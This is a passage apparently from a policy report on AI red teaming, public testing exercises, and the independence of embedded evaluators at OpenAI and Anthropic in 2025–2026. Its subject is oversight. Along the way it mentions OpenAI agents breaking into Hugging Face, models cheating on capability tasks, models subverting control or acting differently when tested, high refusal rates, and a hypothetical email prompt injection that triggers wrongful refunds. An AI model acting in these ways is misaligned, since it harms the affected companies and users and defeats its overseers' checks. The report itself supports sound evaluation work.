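OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as much as 70% of the time in tests for invented facts, which avoided errors but made them less useful. They were also easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, though very good at keeping hidden instructions secret.

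The exercise seems to have mostly confirmed problems OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI says the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, though some of Anthropic's tests covered unfamiliar behavior, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. All the models tested were already on sale when the exercise began, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The findings could influence later models but not delay the launch of the ones tested.

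Comparisons between the two companies' models are also shaky. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red teamers had developed to break its own models. Claude did well, but those attacks weren't designed for it. Anthropic had no access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work with that model. Both companies warn against precise comparisons for reasons like these.

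A competitor has a motive to find faults, though it may be gentler when the company it is testing is about to publish a report on the competitor's models. Rivals are also less likely to question practices they share. Two companies that sell AI models to the public can check each other's safeguards, but neither is well placed to judge whether the public should accept the remaining risk.

### A national exercise in the United States

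Members of the public have no special knowledge of AI, but they use it in ways that specialists might not think of. NIST invited them to take part in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the abstract of the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, on the red teaming in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and that 457 people did.

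The participants tried to make a TV guide reveal the endings of shows, a meal planner suggest food its user could not eat, and a travel planner state falsehoods. One example in the instructions was a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. According to the pilot report (NIST, 2025), each task stood in for something more serious. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, unsuitable meals represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and false travel advice represented any falsehood a model states with confidence. An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

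This design let anyone take part without learning anything dangerous. However, nobody knows how well the results carry over to dangerous information, because a developer may have put far more effort into protecting instructions for a weapon than into protecting the ending of a TV series.

NIST compared the red teamers with two other kinds of tester. One was a fixed list of prompts, and the other was a group of people who simply used the applications for their own purposes. It combined several ratings into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. These are its example results for three applications:

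| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each kind of testing gave the worst score for one application. The TV guide got a higher risk score from people who were not trying to break it than from people who were. Most of the difference came from the users' questionnaires, which gave a score of 5.00, while annotators who read the same conversations gave 3.58. The users apparently minded something that the annotators did not see or did not count. NIST warns that scores for different applications are not comparable, and it is still working out how to measure their uncertainty, so some of these gaps may be noise.

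Annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. In 741 uncalibrated judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in the other 111 (15%). The questions were about recipes, travel and television, where the rules were fairly simple.

The 30 highest scorers took part in a second exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference. Working in two teams, they tested office software from four organisations against six categories of risk, and judged whether NIST's list of risks was useful for this work. Kennedy and colleagues say the group still had a broad mix of backgrounds. But its members were less than 7% of those who enrolled, and the organisers had selected them for their skill at breaking models, so they were closer to an expert team recruited from the public than to a sample of the public.

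Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises give testers a better grounding in local norms and help small companies that could not pay for red teaming. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the events, and their short paper does not report how many flaws the model owners fixed. The approach has continued in some form. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

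### Singapore's challenge in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024 to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude and Llama. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part, from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 300 others took part online from seven countries. They tested the models in English and in a language of their own region.

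Before testing, the experts met in online workshops to list the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. They started from categories in an existing benchmark, to which India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance. IMDA then told the testers to write as ordinary users instead of attackers. In half a day they recorded 1,335 biased replies. Flattering questions worked particularly well. For example, models often gave a biased answer when asked which South Korean province has the prettiest people.

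Testers needed only one message for 86.1% of these successes, but the scoring system had encouraged short exchanges because IMDA wanted material for automated tests. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for the rest. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English but does not prove it, because the models would have failed at the same rate in both if testers also wrote about 69% of their prompts in regional languages. IMDA notes that the testers' language skills influenced the result and treats its figures as indicative.

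This need not contradict Microsoft's finding that English safety training carried over well to other languages. Recognising a stereotype about a particular province probably requires more local knowledge than refusing to help with a crime.

The next challenge tested complete applications instead of models for leaks of private data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries attended, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Darshini Ramiah of IMDA told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*) that guardrails that look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users change language or script, or use regional slang.

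### Who decides what counts as harm?

The Singapore organisers plausibly assumed that people from different countries would notice different harms, but their exercise did not test this, because each country's group wrote its own prompts and worked from its own list. To test it, researchers would have to show the same saved replies to people with different backgrounds and compare their ratings. They should also ask each person to rate some replies twice, to separate real disagreement between groups from inconsistency in each person's ratings.

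If backgrounds do matter, the usual practice of averaging ratings can hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 testers read a reply, and ten of them belong to a group that it demeans. Nine of those ten call it harmful, as do nine of the other 90. The overall rate of 18% may look like a minor complaint, even though 90% of the demeaned group objected. A company that wants to detect such harms has to recruit enough of the people likely to suffer them and report their answers separately.

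These people can recognise an insult or an obstacle that others would miss, but they can't tell from their own experience how common it is, and they may not know its technical cause. The work can also hurt them. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposure to harmful content is a particular concern for members of marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay and informed consent.

Singh and colleagues have a more basic objection, based on their interviews and the public events they observed, which is that the public can report a system's faults but has no say in whether to build it or what it is for. Writing for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, they say that in most exercises organisers gather a group, give it access to a system, invite it to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the system and test later ones. Someone else has already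 made the decisions about purpose and whether to build by the time the public arrives.

They accept that public events teach people how AI models fail, but ask whether the public in these events is something to protect or a resource companies use. They would rather start from people's everyday experience of harm, and bring it in early enough to change a system during development.

The two exercises mostly support this. Singapore's experts helped define what counted as bias, which gave them more influence than ARIA's participants had, but they too tested finished models. Ahmad and colleagues concede that developers need to do more to include the public in decisions about how models should behave, but red teaming may not be the best way to do that. Before the online shop builds an AI that decides on refunds, for example, it can ask its customers whether they would accept one.

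### The case for small expert teams

Companies have good reasons to keep some testing small. An unreleased model contains trade secrets, and each additional tester might leak them. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers often have research or business interests of their own, so early access can give them an unfair advantage over others in their field.

A stronger reason to keep some testing private is that the findings can be dangerous. If a tester discovers a new way to extract instructions for a biological weapon, 457 strangers could not reliably keep it secret until the company fixes the flaw. Running UK AISI's work on biological safeguards as a public event would have been reckless.

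Skill and cost also limit which outsiders can take part. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that most people who can do expert red teaming at scale already work for AI developers, and the attack on ChatGPT Agent required people who understood both software security and language models. Human red teaming is expensive even when it is not secret. Ahmad and colleagues say that organisations with less money may be unable to do it at scale, and IMDA is exploring automation because human testing and annotation take so many resources.

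These arguments justify small teams for work on weapons, serious security flaws and unreleased models. They are much weaker for stereotypes, bad advice and unequal service, where a leaked finding would embarrass the company but not help anyone commit a crime. A company that uses only a small expert team to test for those problems is mainly saving money, and it risks missing what its customers would have noticed.

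### Researchers nobody invited

Uninvited researchers choose their own targets and can investigate things a company would prefer to leave alone. They usually see only the released product, so they may spend weeks on a flaw the company already knows about, and they cannot tell which safeguard failed. They also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because testing safeguards often violates the terms of service.

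In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers protect such people if they act in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue them (the legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for doing the research (the technical safe harbour). Kennedy and colleagues cite the proposal among the calls for more third-party testing.

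The technical promise is hard to keep because researchers and criminals would send much the same prompts. OpenAI expects to detect, through its monitoring, anyone who repeatedly tries to develop a universal jailbreak, and eventually to ban them. If the company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim, so someone has to check who is asking for an exemption. A university or another outside body would suit that job better than the company, which could turn away the critics it likes least.

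In the companies' own accounts from 2025, the clearest concessions went to testers they had already agreed to work with. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts while UK AISI was testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed filters for each other. These changes gave those testers much of what the technical part of the safe harbour would provide, but didn't help researchers without an agreement.

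Open contests give more people permission to test models. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, held one with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in 22 models, whose names the organisers kept hidden. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. That is cheap compared with hiring specialists, though it leaves out the cost of running the contest, and many of the successes may repeat the same trick. The organisers also chose the models, the behaviours and the dates, so the contest does not cover someone who notices an unexpected fault in a product a month later.

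## How independent are evaluators who need the company's permission?

Uninvited researchers can say what they like about a released product, but they see only what its customers see. An external evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests its systems or reviews its safety claims) sees more, but only with the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw. Suppose the online shop hires an outside firm to check its refund assistant. The shop could choose a firm known for lenient reports, pay it generously, limit the test to emails in English, keep the payment tool switched off, and delete the worst paragraph before publication. Any one of these could make the report misleading, even if the firm were free to decide everything else.

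An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who controls its access, and who controls the published text.

### How a company can influence the result

In 2025 the developer usually held most of this control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms it used. OpenAI chose its evaluators and offered all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, though some declined. Payment never depended on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to flatter, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a weaker one. Evaluators used their own methods but needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, so that the company could check for confidential information and factual errors. The contract extracts OpenAI released also class the contract's terms as confidential, so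 an evaluator bound by them would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to.

Scope includes time and method as well as topic, and both can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. It also reports that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's staff read the transcripts and excluded successes the model had achieved by cheating. An evaluator without time to read the transcripts would have published the higher figure.

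OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable, since a clumsy test setup makes a model look less capable than it is. But it also means that the company being evaluated supplies part of the method.

Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It had already reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, gives 20 business days as the minimum an independent evaluation often needs. SecureBio followed the standard by disclosing the shortfall, which lets readers know how limited the test was.

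### The case for working inside the company

Some evaluators argue that no amount of time with a finished model would be enough. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose well before the stage at which outsiders usually test.

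Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Apollo hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. An outside evaluator who is given only the finished refund assistant can't find out that the shop ignored three warnings while building it.

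METR had been moving in this direction for a year. When it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. When it reviewed a later Anthropic report, METR read five passages that the company had cut from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

METR then ran a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could use, and METR then wrote a public report that they had no right to approve. These terms were better than OpenAI's the year before. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving its information,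 so readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left.

When companies drop out silently, an industry can look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious problems. If two of those three drop out, readers see serious problems at one company in eight, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%.

METR also reported that companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and that it mentioned a redaction only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though a careful author might have done the same for purely editorial reasons. METR took no fee from these companies, but it still softened its approach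 because it would need their cooperation again.

### Two assignments at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. Both could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Their 61-page report for the company described the weaknesses they found. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended.

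The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and that METR and Redwood had no right to disclose on their own that it had done so. The second term does more harm than the first, because it leaves readers unable to tell a complete summary from one missing its most important findings. If the evaluators were free to object to redactions, their silence would give readers some reassurance.

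OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said publicly that they had not verified this. The exercise therefore included repairs but no retest. OpenAI also said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, which is plausible, but outsiders have no independent evidence of it. The terms were still generous by the standards of 2025, when evaluators mostly tested models and could rarely read a company's internal code.

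The second assignment was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI and the investigators initially planned for much less time, two days on site, but the work grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They could not run the model most involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

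The investigators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. The investigators mostly used an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. OpenAI paid for this use, which would have cost about $400,000 at its normal prices, so the investigators depended on the company for their tools as well as their evidence.

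OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had left out nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They defended the findings and spoke well of the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged making some judgement calls partly out of concern that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. That concern is reasonable, but it gave OpenAI strong influence without OpenAI having to ask for anything.

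### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step he promised to embed independent evaluators, who could publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

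On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

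Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. That business could suffer if Accenture's own evaluators found Anthropic's models unsafe to sell. NPR noted that neither company addressed this possible conflict of interest in its press release. Nobody has shown that it affected Accenture's evaluation work, which had barely begun, but a reader of a favourable report would have good reason to wonder whether it had. Accenture is, however, large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which may not be true of a small evaluator that relies on one developer.

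More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on the same day, and over 200 had signed by October. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains their five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes a payment depend on their findings.
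2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are limited in time and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
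4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except for the data of customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Accenture's sales partnership appears to breach the first condition. Anthropic's payments to Accenture do not, since the signatories ruled out only payment that depends on the findings. Some signatories, including the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Humane Intelligence, had an interest of their own, because their organizations test AI systems and might want the work that went to a consulting firm. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had no such obvious stake.

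### The dispute over publication rights

The letter's signatories accepted intellectual property as a reason for redaction, and the negotiations stalled on this point. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

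Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

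A week later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees could talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions were customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR would publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up any right to block them. Anthropic could still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

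These are the best terms any evaluator is known to have obtained from a large developer in 2026. They meet most of the letter's conditions, although exempting model architecture goes further than protecting customers and third parties. They also apply to only one organisation. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers and that METR alone is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

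Anthropic lists freedom to publish among the things an evaluator of advanced models needs, so the lowest tier does not meet its own standard. The tiers also give evaluators an incentive to earn the company's trust, because trust brings better access. They could earn it through competence and discretion, but they may suspect that mild reports would help.

METR's six researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't choose or remove them.

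### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which would do rather different work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months. They would examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR could set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

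Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also passed on a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to the blue team's job than to independent evaluation.

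Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

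Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, since one engineer may have misunderstood what happened, but it gives the company a say over which testimony readers see. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who talked. Employees would worry about being identified after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over information they had shared in an outside collaboration.

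OpenAI also decides in advance which employees can speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage the people an investigator most needs to hear from. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask for access to other employees and request formal statements about things they learn informally, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio.

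Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs but does not pay Transluce. It approves each member of the team and decides every request for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

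Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about it. This is a large gap, because the danger of internal models was one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but belongs to the same organisation. Customers and neighbouring companies will have to trust it to act on the findings.

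### Do the agreements keep the promise?

The agreements give evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems as they arise. Mowshowitz added that no assessor had the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

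Mother Jones objected that a company under independent investigation should not have the final say on so much of the investigation, or give each investigator different terms. Different terms are partly justified, since an organisation that tests training needs different material from one that reviews documents. But they make it hard to tell whether a gap in the combined results reflects a gap in access.

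OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The announcement calls the agreements a first phase and links them to the voluntary White House accord of September. However, Mowshowitz points out that the announcement does not mention Altman's pledge.

At the end of November, it was too early to judge the programme by its results. Transluce had not started, and Apollo's four months would last until at least mid-March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Whether those projects happen on the broader terms will be better evidence of OpenAI's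 intentions than the wording of the first announcement.

The main arrangements of 2025 and 2026 compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Choice of evaluator | Money | Scope | Access | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment; some decline | Evaluators use their own methods on agreed topics | Mostly models close to release | OpenAI must approve it |
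| METR at four developers, February–March 2026 | METR, but companies can leave silently | METR takes no fee | METR | Internal models and unpublished information | METR's, but companies approve non-public facts |
| METR–Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | By agreement with OpenAI | METR takes no fee | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Two escorted researchers | A summary, which OpenAI can redact silently |
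| METR–Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face incident, 2026 | By agreement with OpenAI | METR takes no fee; OpenAI covers AI use | One incident | Six days, with fuller data on the last visit | Evaluators', after OpenAI's redactions and comments |
| Accenture at Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Testing and red teaming of models | Employee-like in principle; details unsettled in October | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports |
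| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's own funds | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of internal risk assessors | METR's, with narrow redactions it can criticise |
| OpenAI's four agreements, November 2026 | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee | Agreed separately with each | OpenAI decides | Evaluators', with redactions and other limits |

Evaluators gained the most control over the published text. In 2025 OpenAI could refuse to approve a whole report, while by late 2026 the better agreements limited the company to redactions that the evaluator could talk about. Evaluators gained far less control over who was chosen and what access they got. The company had agreed to every evaluator in the table, and no outside authority could have made it let in someone else.

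### Trade secrets, security and rivals

The companies have real reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator who studies how a company trains its models learns things that would be valuable to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI told evaluators they feared that embedded staff might take such knowledge to a rival, according to Reuters's sources. This is likely because the field is small, with a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide by an estimate NPR quotes, and people with the right skills often move between them and the developers.

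Security is a separate problem. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and evaluators can be attacked. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held unreleased models or a list of unfixed flaws would be a more tempting target.

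These reasons support some restrictions much better than others. Requiring evaluators to use company laptops that stay on the premises protects secrets without affecting what the evaluators conclude, and so does a waiting period before their staff can work for a rival. Another proposal in the October talks was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This might catch someone stealing secrets, but it would also make private conversations with company staff almost impossible.

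Confidentiality is hardest to handle when the secret is also the evidence for a finding. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its users. Readers cannot judge that claim without knowing something about the method, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Redacting the details but leaving the conclusion is a fair compromise, provided the evaluator can say that the redacted details support the conclusion. Secrecy is not a good reason to hide the redaction itself.

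### Pooled or public funding

Anthropic, among others, wants pooled or public money to replace direct payment in the long run. With a common fund, an evaluator would not lose income for annoying one company. This would matter most for firms like Accenture, and for small evaluators that cannot afford to work for nothing. The letter's signatories similarly called for funding that would continue after unflattering findings.

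METR shows the limits of a common fund, because it says it already takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR itself says that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. A common fund could pay for the computing, but METR would still need access to the models, and the personal relationships would remain.

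Public money does not guarantee public reports either, since UK AISI left OpenAI to publish most of what is known about its tests there.

### Assignment by a third party

If a company chooses its own evaluator, it can look for a lenient one. Suppose five firms are qualified to assess a weak safeguard, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing it. If a third party picks the firm at random, the safeguard has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can sound out all five beforehand and hire one that would pass it, the safeguard passes as long as at least one such firm exists, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The bias comes entirely from the company's choice, since every firm in this example is honest.

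Real companies can't predict evaluators' verdicts that well, and some may prefer a strict evaluator because its approval would carry more weight. OpenAI chose Apollo and METR after both had published awkward findings about AI companies, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply looking for the mildest critics. But a rule that relies on a company's good judgement is least reliable when the company has something to hide.

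Assigning evaluators would be hard because there are so few of them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have encountered those they assess. If the assigning body excluded every firm with ties to the developer, it might have few left to choose from, and those might be busy. It could instead accept some ties and disclose them, or pair evaluators who have ties with others who don't. The assigning body would also need oversight. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

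An assigned evaluator is also of little use if the company can refuse it access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms, and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A voluntary scheme could still work if enough companies joined and leaving it looked suspicious. METR's design is the opposite, because it allows silent exits.

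### A right to say what could not be checked

The easiest remedy is to let evaluators publish the limits of their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce plans to use the AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it works under. A company can grant this right without revealing any secrets, so it would struggle to object on grounds of security or competition.

Reporting how many requests a company refused, and whether the refusals affected the conclusions, lets readers adjust their confidence in an evaluation. If Transluce reports that OpenAI approved 18 of 20 requests and that the two refusals did not affect its conclusions, readers can rely on those conclusions more than if OpenAI had refused half. They still won't know whether the missing material was harmless. A company might refuse a request because it would expose a customer's data or because it would expose a scandal,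 and the evaluator may be unable to tell which. Letting a board committee or another outsider inspect the refused material would help.

The right also works only if evaluators use it. METR could mention redactions in its review of the four developers but set a high bar for doing so, partly to protect its relationships with them. A standard that required every evaluator to list all refused requests and redactions would remove that choice, so no evaluator would look hostile for listing them.

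METR and Redwood used this kind of right when they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, so readers knew that the evidence did not show whether the repairs worked. OpenAI could have made that caveat unnecessary by inviting the two researchers back to repeat their tests.

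## What happens between finding a risk and acting on it?

METR and Redwood could describe the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI decided what to do about them. Once an internal red team has written down a finding, other people likewise control what happens to it, and they can lose track of it without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### The path of one finding

Suppose the online shop's red team finds on 3 March that an instruction hidden in an email can make the assistant pay a wrongful refund. The attack works in 6 of 10 attempts, needs no technical skill and can cost the shop up to £200 each time. The shop plans to offer the assistant to all its customers on 1 April.

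The red team first gives the finding a severity rating, which usually combines how bad the result would be with how easily someone could cause it. Nobody would get hurt here, but anyone could carry out the attack and repeat it, so the team rates the finding high. The payments engineers argue for medium, because the shop's fraud checks would catch a customer who repeated the attack often. They know the fraud checks better than the red team, but they would also have less work if the rating dropped. The log should therefore keep both ratings with the reasons for each, and somebody outside both teams should settle the dispute.

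The shop then needs to make one person responsible for the finding, because if it assigns the whole payments team, each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. It names the head of payments, who can tell engineers to stop other work. A junior engineer could be blamed if the problem weren't fixed, but wouldn't have the power to move engineers onto it.

The deadline should depend on the flaw's severity, not on how busy the engineers are. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet, and 30 days for flaws rated high. The shop sets 20 March, which leaves time for a retest before launch. It also has to decide what happens if the owner misses that date. Holding the launch until she has either repaired the flaw or signed a risk acceptance gives her a reason to deal with it, which she wouldn't have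 if the launch went ahead unless somebody objected.

The head of payments could repair the flaw by requiring human approval for refunds, or accept the risk for small amounts. If she accepts it, she should record the expected loss, who would bear it and when the decision expires. She can reasonably risk £200 of the shop's money. But if the same attack exposed customers' addresses, someone more senior should decide, because she would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who know nothing about it.

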